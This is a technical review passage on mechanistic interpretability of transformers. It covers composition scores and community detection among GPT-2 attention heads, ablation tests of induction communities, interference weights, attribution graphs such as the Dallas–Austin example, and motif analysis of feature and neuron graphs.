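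Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between those directions. C is high only if both components concentrate their weight on a few directions and those directions align.

The same formula gives the chance level of C. The squared cosines between any direction and the d perpendicular axes of the residual stream sum to 1, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with each axis. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so by chance it also averages 1/d, whatever the two matrices are. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level of C is about 0.036.

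C can reach 1 only if both components use a single direction, as neurons do. A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through 64 directions. If two heads spread their weight evenly over the same 64 directions, C would be only √(1/64) = 0.125, so even a small score can indicate a close match.

Pairs of heads in a trained model usually score far from chance. In the K-composition channel of GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% score at least two below. In a randomly initialised model, each of these groups contains only about 2% of pairs. A score below chance means that the two heads use directions closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. In Pythia-160M, the high scores appear within the first 1,000 training steps, and most of the low ones develop later.

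*The Communication Map* compares each pair of heads with other trained pairs in the same channel and the same number of layers apart. It keeps only the exceptional pairs, holding the expected share of false positives to 5%, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges. Keeping every pair two standard deviations above chance would retain almost half of them.

Heads eight layers apart are nearly twice as likely to be linked as heads in adjacent layers (11.8% of pairs compared with 6.4%). But the method uses a separate standard for what counts as a link at each distance, so this doesn't show that distant heads are more strongly coupled.

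### Modularity and the Louvain method

The usual score for a division into communities is modularity. It compares the edges inside communities with the number expected if the same edges were placed at random and every node kept its number of connections:

Q = (1/2m) · Σ over i, j of [ w_ij − k_i · k_j / 2m ] · δ(c_i, c_j)

Here w_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, k_i is the total weight of the edges at node i, and m is the total weight of all edges. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise.

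Take two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, with one extra edge between C and D. There are 7 edges and so 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains 3 of the edges, and its nodes hold 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of the ends. If the ends were paired at random, both ends of an edge would fall in a given triangle with probability (7/14)² = 1/4. Treating each triangle as a community gives

Q = 2 × ( 3/7 − 1/4 ) = 0.357

Moving C into the other triangle's community lowers Q to 0.122, and putting all six nodes in one community lowers it to 0.

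Larger graphs have too many possible divisions to check, so researchers often use the Louvain method:

1. Put each node in its own community.
2. Go through the nodes one at a time, moving each to whichever neighbour's community raises Q the most, until no move raises it.
3. Merge each community into a single node, add up the edges between communities, and return to step 2. Stop when Q no longer rises.

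The result can depend on the order of the nodes, so repeating the search with different random seeds is worthwhile. Louvain also finds a positive Q in graphs with no real communities, because it searches for the best of many divisions and some will score well by chance.

### Five communities in GPT-2 small

*The Communication Map* applies Louvain to its head graph, ignoring edge direction and giving more weight to pairs linked through more than one channel. Of the model's 144 heads, 133 form one connected graph with 717 links. Louvain divides them into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283.

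That modularity score is weak evidence of communities, because a standard approximation for random graphs gives a best modularity of about 0.27 for 133 nodes and 717 links of equal weight. The comparison is rough, since the real links have unequal weights and some heads have many more links than others. A better test would compare the score with those of randomly rewired versions of the actual graph that keep each head's number of links.

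The stability of the division is more convincing. Across ten seeds, the average agreement with the first result was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. A random graph usually has many different divisions with similar scores, so results from different seeds should agree less. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities don't simply match the layers. All five of the model's strongest induction heads fell in the 30-head community with every seed, whereas five heads chosen at random would share a community only about 0.2% of the time. Two of the three Name Mover Heads from the IOI circuit also fell in the 30-head community with every seed.

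*The Communication Map* tests whether this community does anything as a group by measuring copying before and after ablating it. The model reads 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Its loss in nats, the negative natural log of the probability it gives to the correct token, averages 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the repeat. The difference of 12.40 nats is the benefit of copying. The table gives the share of this benefit that disappears under mean ablation, next to the median for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

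| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Copying destroyed | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| A previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it excludes the heads already known to matter. Removing the other 25 heads destroys most of the copying, so the weights alone were enough to identify heads that a search for induction heads would miss.

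Redundancy explains only some of these numbers. Ablating the previous-token head and the other 24 heads together does 72.9% damage, while their separate effects add up to only 15.4%, as expected of parts that back each other up. Ablating the five induction heads and the remaining 25 together does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, as expected of consecutive steps. However, two effects this large could hardly have added up, since damage rarely exceeds 100%. One explanation is that several heads can supply the record of the previous token, which the induction heads then use.

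The result holds up well in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating a community of 47 heads destroys 93.4% of copying and ablating matched random sets destroys 2.0%. In larger models, the communities become too big to be very informative. The one in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating it destroys 97.1% of copying, but ablating layer-matched random sets destroys 90.5%, because about half of their heads had to come from the community. Ablating random sets of 443 heads from outside the community destroys only 2.9%, so the boundary separates heads that matter for copying from heads that don't. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random sets does nearly as much damage as ablating the community, so the test is uninformative.

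All of these ablations target the community that contains most or all of the known induction heads. The functions of the other four communities in GPT-2 small remain unknown.

### Large weights can be useless

The graph also depends on how one measures alignment. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score, which is the same as C for two heads, gives most weight to the few directions in which the matrices are largest. Their alternative treats all 64 directions of a head equally:

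PK = Σ over i of cos²θ_i

The angles θ_i measure how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions another head reads from. If the heads share ten directions and the rest are perpendicular, PK is 10. Random sets of directions in GPT-2 small would have a PK of about 5.3.

Over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the channel. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Restricting a comparison to extreme cases lowers the correlation. But these are the pairs researchers draw edges between, and the two measures produce visibly different diagrams. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how well each measure picks out the heads with known roles in IOI. The projection kernel had an average precision of 0.395 and the composition score 0.265.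 A quarter of the heads counted as correct, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

Neither measure shows whether the model uses an edge. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give the clearest evidence that a large weight can be useless. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then calculated the direct connections among its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. These connections all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they have to share directions, and strengthening one can create others by accident. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

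The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight does little damage because other paths through the model favour better completions and outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The "utions" weight is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. But some large weights are useful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on tokens that begin Chinese characters.

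Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Effectiveness was a much better guide to what could be removed than size was. But close to half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so removing interference weights would still leave tens of millions of connections.

These results come from a tiny model and concern tokens and features, so they don't show what share of the 1,051 edges in GPT-2 small is interference. They do show that a strong edge doesn't necessarily benefit the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was the main reason their team studied graphs for single prompts instead of the whole model.

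*The Communication Map* offers some evidence that strong connections are in use, at least between neurons. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs of neurons have a coupling of 0.5 or more, whereas almost none would by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31 in absolute value, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These correlations don't show that the connections improve the model's predictions.

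### Edges from activity

An activity graph avoids the problem of unused connections because it is built from the model's activity on real text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, borrow the approach from neuroscience, where researchers link brain regions that are active at the same time. They measure a head's activity on each token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and the edge between two heads is the correlation between their activities over many tokens. Heads' activities can be correlated merely because they all read the same stream, so the researchers also build a second version of the graph, in which they remove the part of each head's activity that the length of the stream's vector predicts.

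The first test was whether such a graph could recover the IOI classes from 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without any IOI prompts. Li and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into communities with Louvain and compared these with the published classes using normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 · I(C; Y) / ( H(C) + H(Y) )

I(C; Y) is how much knowing a head's community C reduces uncertainty about its class Y, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. NMI is 1 if communities and classes match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. NMI was 0.41 for the plain correlations and 0.37 for the corrected ones, compared with 0.05 for the same architecture with random weights.

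The gap between 0.05 and 0.41 overstates the success, because with only 26 heads in seven classes, some agreement will arise by chance. When Li and colleagues kept the trained model's communities and shuffled the class labels, NMI averaged about 0.17. The real scores are well above this, so the partial recovery is probably not due to chance.

Depth could explain some of the remaining match between the communities and the IOI classes. Heads in the same layer have strongly correlated activity, and several IOI classes occupy only one or two layers. Communities that only separated early heads from late ones would therefore match the classes better than shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels only among heads in nearby layers would test this.

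Li and colleagues also report purity, the share of the IOI heads that fall in the most common community for their class. It was 0.85 and 0.81 for the two graphs, compared with 0.70 with random weights and about 0.66 with shuffled labels. Purity tends to be high when communities are large, and a single community containing every head would score 1. Their procedure tends to produce large communities. They multiply the chance term in the modularity formula by a setting γ, try 16 values from 0.5 to 2, and keep the division with the highest Q. Raising γ can only lower the best possible Q, so this rule favours the lowest value, which gives the fewest and largest communities.

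The second test used the fact that attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B share keys and values. Each layer has 32 heads with their own queries but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by a group of four heads. The shared matrices guarantee that heads in the same group have nearly identical incoming K- and V-composition edges in the weight graph. The activity graph is a better test because those heads could still have behaved differently. Within a layer, the average absolute correlation was 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in different groups. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% when Li and colleagues shuffled the groups within each layer. This difference is far too large to be chance, but it is only 11 percentage points.

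Li and colleagues then compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, which has the same width and the same number of layers and heads. For each model, they correlated the strengths of the weight edges with those of the activity edges.

| Part of the model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | not given | 0.40 |
| Middle layers | 0.20 | not given |
| Late layers | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Whole model | −0.03 | 0.00 |

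They attribute the contrast mainly to how the models were trained. But the architectures also differ. Pythia encodes token positions differently from GPT-2 and runs each layer's attention heads and MLP block in parallel rather than in sequence. Comparing only these two models can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

The last row matters more for classification because it shows that, across each whole model, the strength of the connection between two heads in the weights barely predicts whether they are active together. A community in one graph may not exist in the other. Part of the mismatch could come from the measure. Li and colleagues use the size of the product, ‖RW‖, without dividing by the sizes of the two matrices, so heads with large weights get strong edges regardless of alignment.

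The groups also depend on the kind of relationship researchers look for. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of interaction between heads in Qwen3-8B-Base, and finds that interactions that preserve information form clearer communities than interactions that transform it. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons in Qwen2.5 models and text samples into modules at the same time, without using edges, so that each module's neurons are especially active on its samples. Its score multiplies the average activity inside modules by a term that penalises very small modules, which favours modules of similar size even if the model's real groups are uneven. The researchers also choose the number of modules in advance.

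### What the null models hold fixed

A result can be unlikely under one null model and ordinary under another, as with the two baselines for IOI. These studies use several null models, each of which rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What it randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated weights | How much weight each component puts on its own directions | Whether the writer's directions line up with the reader's |
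| Rewired graph | Each head's number of edges | Which heads the edges connect |
| Scrambled activity | The overall pattern of fluctuation in each head's activity | Whether heads fluctuate at the same time |
| Shuffled heads | The layer each head belongs to | Which head in the layer has which edges |
| Shuffled labels | The communities and the size of each class | Which head has which label |
| Random-weight model | The architecture and the text | Everything learned in training |

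Rotating the weights tests whether two heads are more aligned than expected by chance, but not whether the graph has communities. Rewiring the graph tests for communities, but can't show that they have a function. None of these null models can show that a group of heads affects the model's output, because none changes the model while it runs.

### What ablation adds

Heads might be active together because they carry out a computation jointly. But they might also respond to the same input and contribute almost nothing, or add something that the model would do better without. All three cases can produce the same community. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tried to distinguish them in four steps:

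1. On each of 2,000 texts, record the largest attention weight of every head at the position where the model makes its prediction. Mark the head as focused if this is above its own median and unfocused otherwise.
2. Fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that here estimates how strongly two heads tend to be focused together after accounting for all the others.
3. Group the heads by the strength of these links and choose one community to test.
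4. Zero-ablate it and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

The search relies partly on prior labels, because Xu used known head types to set the number of groups and choose which community to test. The table shows the change in loss, so a positive number means worse predictions.

| Model and text | Heads in the community | Change after ablating it | Average for random sets |
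|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, induction test | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, induction test | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, texts used to find the community | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the first four rows as passes, but the second as only a weak one. The clearest pass is OLMo 1B on ordinary text, where ablating a community of ten heads cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating each random set slightly reduced the loss. However, the community lies entirely in the first two layers, and Xu's general procedure draws random heads from anywhere in the model, so some of the gap may reflect the importance of early layers rather than of these particular heads.

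Pythia 1B on ordinary text is harder to interpret. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later parts of the model reconstruct most of what the ablation removed, and recommends logits and accuracy as more reliable than loss. The formula for the loss on one prediction allows a simpler explanation:

loss = log( Σ over tokens t of exp(z_t) ) − z_correct

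Here z_t is the logit of token t. If the last term falls by 3.00 and the loss barely changes, the first term must have fallen by about 2.95, so the competing tokens' logits fell nearly as much as the correct token's. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the predictions. The drop in the correct token's logit is therefore weak evidence of damage, and the fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence.

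The failure in OLMoE shows most clearly why ablation is needed. Xu first searched all the ordinary texts together and found groups unrelated to the known types of head. Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by which of OLMoE's experts (separate groups of MLP weights) they used, and searched each set separately. In one set, the agreement with known types rose to 0.191, on the same scale as the agreement between Louvain seeds. Ten random sorts of the texts gave at most 0.151, so the pattern was unlikely to be chance. But ablating the best-separated community from this set improved the model's predictions, and did so more on texts outside the set. OLMoE does have heads that matter as a group, such as the four induction heads in Xu's other study, but this search found a different group.

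Random ablations also reduced the average loss in all the tests on ordinary text, which suggests that the models are often confidently wrong at the positions Xu chose. Heads that hurt predictions there might help elsewhere, so when a community fails an ablation test, that rules out a role in the behaviour tested but not in others.

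## What do the shapes of feature and neuron graphs show?

A graph of whole attention heads and MLP blocks can hide the steps of a computation, so much recent circuit research uses learned features or single neurons as nodes instead. Even a short prompt then produces a graph with hundreds of nodes. That is too many to read one by one, so researchers have started to measure the shapes of these graphs.

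### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using millions of learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero on any given token.
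2. They swap the features in for the MLP blocks, which gives a replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, they add an error term wherever the features fail to match the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run.
4. They compute an edge for every pair of nodes in which one affects the other directly.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

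Freezing in step 3 makes step 4 simple, because the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

where a_s is the activity of s and w_s→t is the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If the input exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature's activity equals the input, and otherwise it is zero.

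The nodes of a feature graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. About a hundred features are active at each position, and the full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore merge similar features into "supernodes" by hand before drawing a diagram.

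### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example comes from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph has an indirect route that matches these two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". A second group of features, which promote the names of capitals in general, feeds the same "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to "say Austin", as if the model had memorised that the two cities go together.

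Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Dallas feature has an activity of 4, the "say a capital" feature has an activity of 2, and the Texas feature gets all its input from the Dallas feature.

| Route to "say Austin" | Calculation | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, directly | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Dallas, through Texas | 4 × 0.75 × 1 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

The total input to "say Austin" is 6, of which Dallas supplies 5. The Texas feature has an activity of 4 × 0.75 = 3, so removing it would halve that input but leave the direct route working.

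The intermediate step doesn't seem to be an artefact of the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the study on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own neurons as nodes. It also finds small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering those neurons changes the answer.

### What the graph leaves out

The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement gave the same top token on half of them. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but this would happen with any transcoder, however poor, so the match is no evidence that the features work the way the model does.

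Error nodes also distort the graph's shape. They represent computation that the features miss, which depends on earlier layers in the real model, but they have no incoming edges in the graph. A path that runs through this computation therefore appears to start in the middle of the network. As a result, paths look too short, and some nodes look like independent sources when they are not.

An attribution graph built with frozen attention has no edges for effects that work by changing attention patterns. It shows what an attention head carries from one position to another, but not why the head attends there. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so such a graph would have no edge for the circuit's central step. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". The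 word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

A newer kind of graph fills part of this gap. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a version from the research group OpenMOSS that adds learned attention features as nodes and lists what makes each one attend from one position to another. The paper includes a Dallas graph of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. An edge that runs through a frozen head in the older graphs can become two edges with a node between them, so path lengths and motif counts from the two kinds of graph are not directly comparable.

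For these reasons, a review of circuit research on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts many of these graphs, treats them as hypotheses to test by intervention. Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs by reversing the sign of a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features responded as predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The effects were mostly in the direction the graphs predicted, but they matched less well in detail. These tests also kept attention frozen, so they can't reveal the missing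 edges.

### Counting three-node patterns

In the Dallas graph, Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" form a feedforward loop, because Dallas affects "say Austin" both directly and through Texas. Despite the name, no path in a feedforward loop returns to its starting point. Biologists know this pattern well from networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Milo and colleagues included it among the motifs they reported in 2002, when they introduced a general method for finding small patterns that occur more often than chance predicts.

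The method looks at every set of three nodes and sorts it by its edges. There are 16 possible patterns, which the network software library igraph lists in its documentation. Nine contain a two-way edge, and one is a cycle in which A affects B, B affects C and C affects A. None of these ten can occur in an attribution graph, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The remaining six are:

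| Pattern | Edges |
|---|---|
| Empty | None |
| Single edge | A→B |
| Fan-out | A→B, A→C |
| Fan-in | A→C, B→C |
| Chain | A→B, B→C |
| Feedforward loop | A→B, B→C, A→C |

The next step is to count each pattern, randomise the graph many times and count again. The z-score of pattern i is

z_i = ( N_i − mean of N_i in the random graphs ) / ( standard deviation of N_i in the random graphs )

where N_i is the number of times the pattern occurs. A z-score of +2 means that the real count is two standard deviations above the random average. Larger graphs tend to give larger z-scores, so to compare graphs of different sizes, researchers divide each score by the length of the whole list:

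SP_i = z_i / √( Σ over j of z_j² )

The 16 values of SP form the graph's motif profile. Two profiles have a cosine similarity of 1 if they have exactly the same shape.

The architecture determines much of a graph's shape before training begins. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied motif analysis to small networks trained on two kinds of synthetic data. Each layer connected only to its neighbours, so these networks couldn't contain feedforward loops, which need an edge that skips a layer. Transformers can contain these loops because the residual stream lets a component read from every earlier layer.

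### A study of 99 attribution graphs

The largest motif count for attribution graphs comes from circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that Lin and colleagues include in a list of community projects. Kenney applied it to 99 Neuronpedia graphs covering arithmetic, code, factual recall, safety and other tasks, and described the results in a forum post in early 2026. The forum rejected the post under its rule against text written by, or with heavy help from, AI, and nobody appears to have replicated the study. The results are worth considering because they are the only ones of their kind, but they need checking.

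Feedforward loops were more common than in the random graphs in all 99 cases, with an average z-score of +25.7. Chains were more common in 97% of cases, with an average of +19.8. Five patterns with two-way edges were rarer than in the random graphs in at least 99% of cases, with average z-scores between −15 and −17. Three-node cycles were rarer in 98% of cases, and the real graphs contained none.

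According to the post, the random graphs kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and allowed edges to run only from earlier layers to later ones. The z-scores are inconsistent with the layer constraint. If every edge in the random graphs ran forward, they could not contain two-way edges or cycles either. The counts would be zero in both the real and the random graphs, and the z-score would be 0 divided by 0. An average of −15 requires random graphs with many two-way edges. Unless the published scores are wrong, the randomisation let edges run backwards. This can be checked in the tool's public code.

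Letting edges run backwards in the random graphs inflates the z-score of feedforward loops, because those graphs then contain fewer of them. The post's graph for a dangerous request that the model refuses has 69 nodes and 876 edges, which is 37% of the 2,346 edges possible without cycles. If those edges joined earlier nodes to later ones at random, they would form about 2,700 feedforward loops. Rewiring such a graph with backward edges allowed, while preserving each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, would leave roughly 1,900, since many sets of three nodes would now contain a cycle or a two-way edge. A random graph without cycles would therefore appear to have unusually many feedforward loops by this test.

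Even with a corrected randomisation, an excess of feedforward loops would show only that the graph is clustered. In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feedforward loop, in which the first node sends edges to the other two and the second sends an edge to the third. Counting feedforward loops in such a graph is therefore the same as counting triangles.

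Clustering in attribution graphs has ordinary causes. Several features often represent almost the same thing, such as the three for the word "digital" in the acronym example, and they connect to the same later nodes. Features at the same token position can also affect one another without going through an attention head. Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn that, in networks generally, one dense group of nodes can supply many overlapping copies of a motif. For example, ten fully connected nodes in an acyclic graph have only 45 edges but contain 120 feedforward loops.

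The signs of the edges could be more informative, because the absence of cycles does not determine them. A feedforward loop is coherent if its direct and indirect routes push the target the same way, and incoherent if they push in opposite directions. If signs were random and equally likely, half of all loops would be coherent. Of the six strong loops the post examines in the Dallas graph, five have only positive edges. In the sixth, the direct edge from a "say a capital" feature to a later one is negative, so it dampens the generic answer. Six loops chosen for their strength are too few for a conclusion, but counting signs across all 99 graphs and comparing them with shuffled signs would test whether coherent loops are more common than chance predicts.

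### Do the profiles separate tasks?

Kenney's motif profiles were very similar across tasks, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.998. Kenney takes this as evidence of a universal structure with small variations by task. But much of the similarity arises because attribution graphs have no cycles, so the five two-way patterns have a count of zero whatever the task. In the average scores, these five patterns contribute more to the squared length of a profile (at least 1,125) than feedforward loops and chains together (about 1,050).

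Technical choices change the profile about as much as the task or the model does.

| What changes | Cosine similarity between profiles |
|---|---|
| The task category | 0.90 to 0.998 |
| The model, on one prompt | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| The pruning threshold, on one graph | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| The type of transcoder, on 21 prompts | 0.981 overall |

The type of transcoder also affects which motif scores highest. With transcoders trained separately for each layer, the feedforward loop scored highest in all 21 graphs. With cross-layer transcoders, the chain scored highest in 13 of the 21. A label such as "dominated by feedforward loops" can depend on how the researcher extracted the features.

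The post reports that 11 of the 16 individual motifs vary significantly by task. But its test of whole motif profiles found no pair of tasks more alike than expected by chance, and the task categories are broad. Raw z-scores can also mislead, because smaller graphs give smaller scores. The post contrasts a chain score of +7.9 for the refused request with +19.4 for Dallas and concludes that the refusal depends less on long sequences of steps, but the refusal graph is also smaller.

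Other measures of shape have not produced clear classes either. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) collected 57 language model failures on tests of instruction following, coding and mathematics, and analysed detailed attribution graphs for 23 of them. Some patterns held across cases, such as which layers mattered most, but no single structural measure divided the failures into clear groups. With only 23 graphs, the study could easily have missed small classes, and a classifier that combines many weak measures might still separate the failures.

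### The same loop can do different things

Even a real excess of feedforward loops wouldn't show what they compute. In the invented Dallas example, the "say Austin" feature receives an input of 6, and removing the Texas feature lowers this to 3. If the "say Austin" feature's threshold is 2, it stays active at half strength, but if the threshold is 4, it switches off. The loop has the same nodes and edge weights in both cases, yet the direct route alone is enough to activate the feature in the first, while both routes are needed in the second. A drawing of the graph doesn't include the threshold, so the difference is visible only when someone removes the Texas feature.

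Biologists reached a similar conclusion about another motif, the bi-fan, in which two nodes each affect the same two targets. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark showed in 2006 that a simulated bi-fan can respond to the same signal in many different ways, depending on the strengths of its interactions, so we can infer little about its function from its structure alone.

The usual biological explanation for the feedforward loop also doesn't fit transformers well. When a gene needs input from both routes, the slower indirect route delays its response, so the gene responds only to lasting signals. A transformer has no equivalent delay while processing one token, because the direct and indirect contributions are both present by the time a layer reads the residual stream. The loop might still check whether two pieces of evidence agree, as the forum post suggests, but counting loops can't test that hypothesis,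 which is about thresholds.

### Grouping nodes by what they do

Motif counts leave out what the nodes represent. Supernodes, which are groups of features, use this information, but Ameisen and colleagues made theirs by hand because they found no automatic method that could produce all the groups they needed. They sometimes grouped features by the text that activated them and sometimes by their effects or connections, depending on the claim they were studying.

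Two later systems group nodes automatically. *ADAG* (2026) groups them by how they function on the prompt, using profiles of which inputs drive each node and which outputs it contributes to. The paper applies this method to a set of questions about capitals, including the Dallas one, in Llama 3.1 8B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model, GPT-5 mini, interpret and group the nodes without using their layer, their token position or the flow of influence between them.

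Grouping features by topic and grouping them by function can give different results for the same graph. A Texas feature and a Dallas feature might share a group by topic, since both concern the same place, but belong in separate groups by function, since one feeds the other. Merging them would remove the chain between them and turn the feedforward loop into a single edge. *ADAG* sets the number of groups in advance, at 64 for the capitals questions, so its output can't show how many kinds of node a graph has.

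### Sorting one neuron's circuits into modes

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire classify smaller circuits, those that pass through a single neuron. Each time the neuron fires strongly, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons its output affected, which gives a small subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode, or one computational role of the neuron. One neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

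Classifying neurons by their connections avoids some of the guesswork in the older practice of collecting the texts that activate a neuron and judging whether they look related. A neuron can do the same job in texts that look unrelated, and different jobs in texts that look similar. Tigges and colleagues used these modes to find that most neurons have one main role.

They focus on strong activity, mainly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, because it accounts for most of the neuron's influence. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's selected experts on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

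AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and the descriptions were tested in two main ways. In the first test, a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and a model can tell a passage about Colorado from a random one without knowing exactly what the neuron does. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token. Putting the predicted activity back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activity does, though it is less informative about weak activity.

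The number of modes depends on how different two subcircuits must be to count as separate. A related estimate counts the jobs of a neuron's poles, Cammarata's term for the positive and negative signs of its activity. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who worked on the same project, notes that these figures also depend on the definition of "one thing", for instance on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one.

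### Neurons or features?

Researchers adopted transcoders, which imitate a computation, and sparse autoencoders, which are similar networks that reconstruct activations, to separate the unrelated things that neurons seemed to respond to. Neurons need no extra training, and a graph of neurons needs no error nodes to account for what a transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues judged that the benefits of cross-layer transcoders outweighed the drawbacks, but noted that the rest of their method works with neurons.

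Part of the original case for features over neurons rested on a poor comparison. Earlier studies often took the "neurons" from the output of an MLP block, after its final matrix had mixed the neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures each neuron before that mixing, which made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap with features from sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The task is easy, since the model only has to prefer "are" to "is" after words like "The parents", and harder behaviours may need many more neurons.

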